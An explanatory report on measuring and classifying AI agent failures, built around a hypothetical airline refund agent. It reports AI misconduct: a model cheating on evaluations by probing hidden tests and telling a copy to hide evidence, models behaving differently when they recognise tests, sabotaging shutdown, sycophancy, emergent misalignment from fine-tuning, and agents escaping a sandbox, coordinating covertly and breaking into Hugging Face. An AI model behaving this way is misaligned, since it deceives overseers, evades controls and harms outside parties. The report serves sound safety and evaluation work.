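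Failure counts are useful only if the airline also records exposure, which is the number of opportunities to fail. An agent that makes three disclosures in 60,000 calls has a rate of one in 20,000, while an agent that makes five in 500,000 calls has a rate of one in 100,000. Reporting only the counts would make the second agent look worse. For disclosures, the best measure of exposure would be the number of calls from impostors, but the airline will usually have to estimate it.

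Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 disengagements, events in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Most companies would want fewer disengagements per mile, but ranking the four by this rate gives a different order from ranking them by total disengagements. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, with a monthly trend of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. But its disengagements varied more than a simple random process would predict. Allowing for this increased the standard error to 0.016, so the apparent improvement could easily have been chance.

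### Do test runs resemble real use?

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates after the new model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates predicted this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

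The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behave, and expect to be able to reduce them.

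The rule of three still applies when conversations are replayed. OpenAI says its experiments with this method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of those from each type of traditional evaluation, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and about 5 percent of replayed ones. If an agent follows the rules more carefully when it detects a test, 30,000 test runs without a failure may give no reliable limit on its failure rate with customers. Replaying conversations reduces this problem, but OpenAI's own results come from a version of the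 method that needs private user data. With a public set of older conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### When do results expire?

A failure rate applies only to the model, prompt, tools and users it was measured with. If the airline rewrites the agent's instructions, its 3 million clean calls are evidence only about the old version. Rerunning some of the old tests can show that average performance hasn't dropped much, but a few hundred tests are too few to rule out a severe failure's rate rising from one in a million to one in 10,000.

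Frequent updates limit what monitoring can establish. If the airline changes its agent every two weeks, each version handles about 50,000 calls. Even if none of them goes wrong, the rule of three supports only the claim that this version fails less than about once in 17,000 calls. To claim a lower rate, the airline has to assume that some of the evidence from earlier versions still applies. That assumption is easier to defend when the update is small, or when a safeguard that the update didn't change would block the failure.

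OpenAI's results suggest that evidence from an older model is still somewhat useful for a new one. Predictions that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model were about as good overall as predictions from replaying conversations. But replaying did better on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The failures studied were common enough to measure, so the results don't show whether the rates of much rarer failures also carry over from one model to the next.

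Test results can become outdated even if the airline changes nothing, because its customers change. An agent that the airline tested on holidaymakers in August may face stranded passengers in January, and a fraud ring that finds a working trick will use it again. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

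## Where does learned, open-ended behaviour blur the categories?

Evaluators can count failures only if they know what a failure is. The airline mostly does, because its agent has one job and a few pages of rules. But people use a general-purpose model to write code, plan holidays and talk about their marriages, and nobody has written down what it should do in every case. Its developers can't work this out from the design either because, as Khlaaf points out, the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

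### What is missing from the specification?

Rabanser and colleagues explain that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet apply to open-ended agents because it requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions, and agents lack all three.

It can be unclear whether an agent has failed, because it can reach the correct outcome in an unsafe way, or produce an outcome that looks acceptable but breaks an unwritten rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photos. This frees up space, and the instruction didn't mention photos, but most people would call it a disaster.

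The demands on an agent are open-ended because it may come across web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed. An overall failure rate is an average over demands, so it means little unless someone knows their mix. Suppose an assistant fails on 1 percent of travel questions and 20 percent of tax questions. If 5 percent of its questions are about tax, it fails about 2 percent of the time, but if half are, the same assistant fails 10.5 percent of the time.

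The operating conditions are also unstated, so an evaluator who finds a hazard may be unable to tell whether it arises under conditions the developer's safety claim was meant to cover.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that a specification in ordinary prose can express almost anything but is ambiguous, while formal rules are precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks. They suggest combining a goal in prose with a few formal limits, such as telling an agent to do what the user wants but never to delete files outside its working folder. That limit would protect the photos only if they were stored outside that folder.

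### Declaring an operating domain

Khlaaf's remedy is to declare an operational design domain for each AI system and assess its risks within that domain. The template has five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards that arise when items under these headings combine. For example, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents darker skin may miss a cancer in a patient with darker skin.

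A general model would need a separate risk assessment for every intended use. Khlaaf defends this by comparing it with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not certify a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf's template lists 17 application areas, eight kinds of people and six routes to harm, which makes 816 combinations before assessors consider protected characteristics or assets. Assessors could dismiss many of these in seconds, but they would still have to check each one. An airline that uses a model for refunds needs only a small part of the list, while the developer that sells the model to airlines, hospitals and law firms would need most of it.

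Users also go outside the declared domain. A developer can state that an assistant is not for medical advice, but users will still ask about their symptoms. The developer can train the model to decline these questions, but recognising them is also a learned behaviour and can fail.

### A right result by a forbidden route

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was unclear what counted as a failure. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

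METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators score these runs:

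| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if evaluators discard the runs with cheating, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

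Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated makes an assumption that may be wrong. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may never have tried. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't show, since finding an answer key is a different ability from writing the program. Discarding the runs would be fair if the model cheated at random, but if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks will make it look too capable.

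METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range the tests can measure. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. The lowest figure is within the measurable range, but it still depends on METR having detected the cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

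When a model succeeds by cheating, the three categories lead to different assessments. An evaluator who checks only results finds no deviation, while one who requires a permitted method records a failure. A hazard analyst would ask what harm the same behaviour could cause elsewhere. Suppose the airline grades its agent by whether the booking record shows "refund paid", and the agent can edit that record. The agent could get a perfect grade without paying any refunds.

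METR's own tests and incidents OpenAI had shared also showed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. In one kind of incident, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see, because it suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model with fewer visible problems, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

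METR says that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or just hiding bad behaviour better. METR's own evaluation was less independent as evidence because OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### When a matter of style becomes harmful

An agent that steals an answer key has broken a recognisable rule. Excessive agreement is harder to classify because some degree of agreeableness is ordinary politeness.

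On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised a problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

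The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as an additional reward during training. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this reward can favour agreement over honesty. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

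The tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about the change in its tone and style.

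OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers this decision the biggest mistake.

The A/B test relied partly on ratings to judge the result, even though ratings had helped cause the problem. A larger test would not have fixed this weakness, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being agreed with.

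Sycophancy can be a quality deviation or a safety hazard, depending on the conversation. Praising a mediocre poem may only please the poet, but if the model praises someone's decision to stop taking prescribed medicine, that person could end up in hospital.

Scale also matters, because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, all with the same default personality. Suppose one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people, asks in a given week whether to stop taking medicine against a doctor's advice. If the update makes the model wrongly agree with one in ten, 500 people a week get dangerous encouragement. In the same week, an A/B test with 100,000 users would include, on average, one person who asked.

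OpenAI has since said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus, so the model's operating domain had changed without anyone declaring it.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to announce even subtle changes.

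### A narrow flaw that signals a broad one

OpenAI could at least have tested for sycophancy, which is a single trait. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case in which training a model to do one thing badly also changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves and arguments for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Models they trained on secure code did not show it.

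An evaluator who found only the insecure code would probably classify it as a quality or reliability problem and ask engineers to fix it. The categories apply to each departure separately, but here a departure in one area was evidence about behaviour in another. Likewise, if the airline fine-tuned its agent on transcripts full of wrongly denied refunds, evaluators would need to check the agent's other behaviour as well as its handling of refunds.

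OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on datasets of bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder to find in a training set.

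Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They found the features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened each one. A feature they call the "toxic persona" had the greatest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that the model already contains a representation of malicious characters, and that training on bad advice makes this representation more active.

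In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62 percent of cases. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

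Researchers disagree about the persona explanation. Some attribute the effect instead to the intent implied by the training data, or to the training process itself. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that supporters of each explanation have tested it on different data, models and training methods, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

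### How common is emergent misalignment?

The effect is real in GPT-4o but less universal than the early examples suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned on both training runs. They also point out that Betley and colleagues had picked their eight main questions for interesting results. On those questions, 20 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

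Rates of this size depend on how researchers grade the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same set of answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Its coherent answers were misaligned 5.9 percent of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent of the time after training on toilet-themed answers. A few percent of misaligned answers may therefore show only that unusual training has weakened a model's safeguards. Gupta and colleagues add that many studies don't rule out a general loss of ability as an explanation.

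Domingues and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, built a larger test to deal with these problems, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, and trained control models on good answers to the same prompts. They also removed test items on the same subject as the training data, because a model that writes malware after being trained on insecure code has not generalised very far.

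They measured each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, the shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If deception rises from 60 to 77 percent, for example, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The same 17-point increase from 0 percent gives a shift of only 0.17. This measure helps compare behaviours with different starting rates, but it can make changes in already common behaviours look dramatic.

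The eight models' shifts, averaged over 13 training sets, ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The controls changed very little. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B had the smallest. It has an unusual architecture, and the training method left one component unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers, which may have limited the effect.

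Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate often behaved differently. When two models had identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20 in 68 percent of cases. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but their deception shift was 0.31. The questions were a good guide to the overall size of the change but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers.

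Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two results are compatible because the largest model Domingues and colleagues studied had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences they found between models could be due to chance.

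### Would better requirements close the gaps?

A requirements engineer might say that nothing here is new. The chemical reactor's software did what its programmers had asked, and the remedy was a better specification. On this view, evaluators struggle to classify these departures only because developers haven't fully specified what their models should do. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree, noting that safety standards in other industries kept the classical concepts and made them more rigorous. They want the same to happen eventually for agents.

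The cheating case supports this view fairly well. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and a task that listed the permitted methods would make its runs easier to score. Research on shutdown also supports it. Some models sabotaged the mechanism for turning them off, which looked like self-preservation, but Gupta and colleagues describe a follow-up investigation that found much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

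But the tasks already disallowed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's strategies, and developers hardly need a longer document to establish that a model shouldn't hide evidence. A clearer rule would settle how to classify such a run, but the model might still break the rule.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for whether the model followed that rule. This supports the engineer's view if a "requirement" includes a way to verify it, as it normally does in safety engineering. Still, it would be hard to specify how much agreement is too much, because the answer differs between a grieving widow and a man about to bet his savings. OpenAI's decision to let testers' impressions block a release suggests that it expects some requirements to stay unwritten.

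Emergent misalignment supports the view least, because the problem came from how training on one subject affected the model's behaviour on others. A more detailed list of forbidden outputs wouldn't have helped, since everyone already agreed that an assistant shouldn't recommend robbing a bank.

Requirements for the training process could help more. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and found that most had learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies during training, making much smaller adjustments to the model reduced misalignment by about three quarters. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples could repair a misaligned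 model afterwards.

These remedies have limits. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this while preserving at least 90% of task performance. To know when to stop, developers also have to test behaviour unrelated to the task. Betley and colleagues' eight questions would not have revealed any problem in the models trained on wrong mathematics answers.

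## How does a classification become a decision?

Suppose the airline must decide whether to release a new version of its refund agent. Evaluators run 200 refund tasks five times each, and the automatic scorer marks 970 of the 1,000 runs as successes. The airline can't decide from that 97 percent alone, because it doesn't know what went wrong in the other 30 runs, or whether anything went wrong in the 970.

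One workable order is to screen every run for hazards, then check for inconsistency between runs of the same task, and then compare quality with the previous version. This order is illustrative and draws on published methods, but no standard prescribes it. Hazards come first because Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a constraint, so better scores elsewhere cannot offset a violation.

Before sorting the results, evaluators should check the answer key so that they don't count correct behaviour as failure. The airline should set its limits before anyone sees the results. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. This short document sets out the system's intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, measurements, tests, monitoring and known limits.

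### Screening every run for hazards

The evaluators check all 1,000 runs against the list of hazards from the airline's hazard analysis. For the identity check, a short program can search the logs for runs in which the agent opened account data before the caller had passed the check, so they don't need a judge model.

The program finds four cases. In three of them, the agent went on to complete the task as specified, so the scorer counted them as successes. An evaluator who read only the 30 failed transcripts would have found one of the four.

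Four runs in 1,000 is 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.1 to 1.0 percent. That interval is too narrow because it treats the runs as independent, although all five runs of a task share the same caller and story. If the four runs came from a single task, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.2. The evaluators would then have seen one task in 200 go wrong, and such requests could plausibly make up as much as 2.8 percent of all requests.

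The airline tolerates one disclosed address per million calls. If one call in 1,000 comes from an impostor, and the agent skips the check for impostors as often as for anyone else, it will serve about four impostors per million calls. Real impostors would probably get through more often, since they can learn which stories work.

The airline therefore doesn't release this version with access to account data. A more precise rate probably wouldn't change that decision, and the fix takes little work. Engineers change the booking system so that it returns nothing until the caller has passed the check, then test the booking system directly.

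Other hazards take judgement to recognise, such as a message that leaves a passenger believing that a meal contains no nuts. If a judge model wrongly flags 3 percent of clean runs, it would add about 30 transcripts per 1,000 runs for people to read, or two and a half hours' work at five minutes each. Reading every flagged transcript is practical for 1,000 runs but not for millions.

A hazard blocks the release only if its estimated rate exceeds the airline's limit for its severity, or if there is too little evidence to show that the rate is within that limit. Without these limits, this order could stop every release, because any agent will do something hazardous if evaluators run it often enough. The limits only partly solve this problem, because there will often be too little evidence about the most severe hazards. For those, the airline will need a safeguard outside the agent.

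### Looking for inconsistency

The 30 failed runs come from 20 tasks, so the agent succeeds in all five runs on the other 180, which gives a pass^5 of 90 percent. If every run had the same independent 97 percent chance of success, pass^5 would be about 86 percent, so the failures are somewhat concentrated in certain tasks.

Suppose each task is run five times, and 16 tasks fail once, two fail twice and two fail every time. A task with a 3 percent chance of failure on each run would fail all five only about once in 40 million sets of five runs, so the last two are almost certainly systematic failures. Both involve bookings from a partner website. The 16 single failures have no obvious pattern.

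The three hazardous runs that the scorer passed should also count as failures, because Pan and colleagues' definition includes unacceptable processes. Counting them lowers the success rate to 96.7 percent. It could also lower pass^5 to 88.5 percent if the three runs came from three different tasks on which the scorer had passed every run.

The decision about refunds, however, depends on the rate of wrong denials. Suppose all 30 failed runs ended in a wrong denial, a rate of 3 percent. The airline can tolerate at most 2 percent if nobody reviews the decisions. Once the booking system enforces the identity check, the airline can release the agent if a staff member reviews each denial. If the reviewer catches nine in ten wrong denials, 0.3 percent of customers will still receive one.

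Correcting the rules for partner bookings would remove ten of the 30 failures. The failure rate would then be exactly 2 percent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the airline should keep the reviewer until it has more evidence.

### Comparing quality last

The evaluators find style faults, such as a repeated refund amount, in 4 percent of runs, up from 3 percent for the previous version. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, even if the runs are independent. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about 22 percent of comparisons.

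The airline records the result and does nothing else. A one-point difference would need about 2,700 independent runs of each version to reach two standard errors, which is a lot of testing for a repeated refund amount. Rewriting the agent's instructions to shorten its messages would also carry a risk, since a 100-word limit that Anthropic tried lowered a score on one of its evaluations.

Leaving this comparison until last saves work, because correcting the identity check and the partner bookings will change the system, and the evaluators would then have to repeat any earlier comparison.

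A run can belong in more than one category. If a wordy message hides the deadline for rebooking a flight, the hazard screen should flag it before anyone counts it as a style fault.

### Where did the failure arise?

After sorting the departures by consequence, engineers still have to find their causes. Pan and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an AI system can fail:

- Level 1 is a technical component, such as the model, the document store or a tool. The airline's document store supplies outdated refund rules.
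- Level 2 is the agent's operating loop, in which it gathers information, plans, acts and checks. The agent skips a check, retries a payment without limit or hands over to staff too late.
- Level 3 is the agent's conduct, meaning whether its actions stayed within what it was authorised to do. The agent opens an account it had no permission to open.
- Level 4 is the network of agents and the people who govern it. One agent summarises a call as "customer verified", and a second agent relies on the summary without checking.

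A single event can involve several levels. When the refund agent serves an unverified caller, it has skipped a check (Level 2) and disclosed data without authorisation (Level 3). If the airline gave the agent access to every account and nobody reviewed that choice, the event also involves a Level 4 problem.

A fault's level doesn't determine its category. An outdated document is a Level 1 fault whether it makes the agent quote the wrong baggage allowance or tell an allergic passenger that a meal is safe.

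Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work through such causes before and after testing. They list the ways each part can fail, then record the likely causes, the effects, the signs that would reveal the failure and the controls that would prevent it. Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI systems. For the refund agent, part of the analysis might be:

| Failure | Level | Likely cause | Sign in the logs | Control |
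|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves an unverified caller | 2 and 3 | Permissions too broad, and a check the agent can skip | Account data opened before the check | Booking system withholds the data |
| Denies refunds on partner bookings | 1 | Outdated rules in the document store | The same denial in all five runs | Corrected rules with an expiry date |
| Repeats a payment | 2 | A timeout that looks like a failed payment | Two payments for one booking | Limit of one refund per booking |

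Traditional FMEA ranks failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. This can rank a trivial failure above a dangerous one. Suppose engineers score the skipped identity check 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 2 for difficulty of detection, and the unwanted baggage rules 2, 8 and 4. The products are 54 and 64, so the baggage rules rank higher. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a priority table that gives the most weight to severity.

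### Matching the response to severity

Pan and colleagues want the response to a detected risk to be stronger when the risk is more severe, starting with extra logging and moving up through pausing the agent, asking a person to confirm, blocking the action and isolating the system.

The airline could log an unnecessary lookup of the baggage rules, ask a person to confirm an unusually large refund, and block any request for account data made before the identity check. If the agent tried to change its own permissions, the airline could cut it off from the booking system.

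The blocking has to happen outside the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every tool call, credential request and external message through a separate control point that the agent cannot alter. Fixed rules there can stop clearly forbidden actions. A second monitor can look at the whole sequence, because actions that are ordinary individually may be suspicious together, such as a refund agent opening 40 bookings during a single call.

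These controls need their own measurements. Those listed by Pan and colleagues include missed high-severity actions, the burden of false alarms, the time taken to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions stopped before they had an external effect. An airline that blocked every action would stop all the unsafe ones but would have an unbearable number of false alarms.

### Recording the fix

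Many industries keep their findings in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Each record links a failure to its cause, the repair and the evidence that the repair worked. For an AI agent, a repair may be a new instruction, narrower permissions or more training.

The airline's record of the unverified callers would include the agent's version, the four transcripts, the number of runs, the severity, the cause and the change to the booking system. Pan and colleagues would add what the agent retrieved, which tools it used, what it changed in its memory, which permissions the system checked, whether a person intervened and how the system recovered. Sensitive details can stay protected as long as investigators can reconstruct the event.

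The evaluators need a record of the number of runs to judge the repair. Suppose they repeat the 1,000 runs after the change and find no unverified callers. If the change had made no difference and the four events were independent, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four fell in the first batch. The second batch is therefore fairly weak evidence that the change worked, and the direct test of the booking system is much stronger evidence.

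Pan and colleagues make this kind of judgement about how often self-driving cars leave autonomous mode. The rate per mile fell by about 7 percent a month at Cruise and 14 percent at Pony AI, and both trends remained clear after they allowed for uneven variation. They conclude that continued testing at these two companies is consistent with real improvement. Waymo's trend was too uncertain to report as progress, so the right decision was to keep monitoring it.

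They also warn against adding collisions to these counts without a model of severity. Collisions are rarer and more serious, and a car can behave dangerously without a driver taking over. The airline would make the same mistake by counting disclosed addresses and repeated refund amounts in one monthly total.

Some agents change themselves, for example by saving new rules for later tasks. Pan and colleagues treat each saved change as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests. They want people to approve the consequential changes.

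### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in an internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

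The incident is hard to place at a single level. Pan and colleagues find all four levels in cyber evaluations of this kind. An agent discovers a way out (Level 1), continues beyond the sandbox (Level 2) and affects real systems without authorisation (Level 3), while the people running the evaluation do not oversee it well enough (Level 4). OpenAI's first diagnosis was similarly broad. According to KQED, the company called for improving the model's alignment, protections during evaluations and monitoring of internal tests.

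If OpenAI had classified the event only as a model failure, the natural remedy would have been more training, which would not have fixed the weak sandbox. If it had classified the event only as a sandbox failure, it could have closed the route the agents had used and left them just as likely to look for another.

OpenAI first said that the agents had tried to get the answers to the test, but METR's August 2026 report on its independent investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

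These findings affect the corrective action. Moving the answers somewhere safer would do little about agents that try to learn how the scorer works, though it might have seemed a sensible repair in July. The message board also suggests a Level 4 failure that the July account didn't include, because the runs were no longer independent. Evaluators who counted the 700 agents as 700 independent failures would get the failure rate badly wrong.

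OpenAI published its own technical report in August. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks. A pause is only the second step, after extra logging, on Pan and colleagues' scale of responses, but this one extended beyond the evaluation where the hazard had appeared.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

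In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI withheld the model, although "did not reliably" sounds like a reliability failure, and a developer that saw it that way might have released the model with a warning about its success rate. Withholding it makes sense if the main concern is what a capable agent can reach once it goes beyond its permissions, since a user who asks for a change to one file can't easily prepare for changes elsewhere.

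The decision also came before the public could use the model, whereas OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease and withdrew it days later.

### What do the rules treat as reportable?

A developer that has classified an event for its own purposes may also have to report it to a government. Legal and policy definitions divide events differently from engineering definitions.

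The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates events that cause harm from events that could, using definitions given in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). An AI incident is an event or circumstance in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident.

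This distinction is close to the engineering one between a hazard and harm, but not identical. If the airline's agent gives a passenger's address to a curious stranger who does nothing with it, a safety engineer might record a near miss. Under the OECD's definitions, it could already be an incident, because the disclosure may breach a privacy law.

Perset and colleagues' framework lists 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory, but gives no guidance on preventing or correcting it. Countries are not legally required to adopt the framework, and those that do can decide for themselves how to respond.

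Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

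The duty was due to apply from August 2026 but is not yet in force. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. General-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template.

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents, with practical examples and a template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance also covers how the reporting duty fits with other reporting laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This matters because one event may fall under several laws. A disclosed address, for example, might be reportable as a breach of personal data even if the AI Act doesn't apply.

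California's law has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds:

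- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

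A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The definitions compare as follows:

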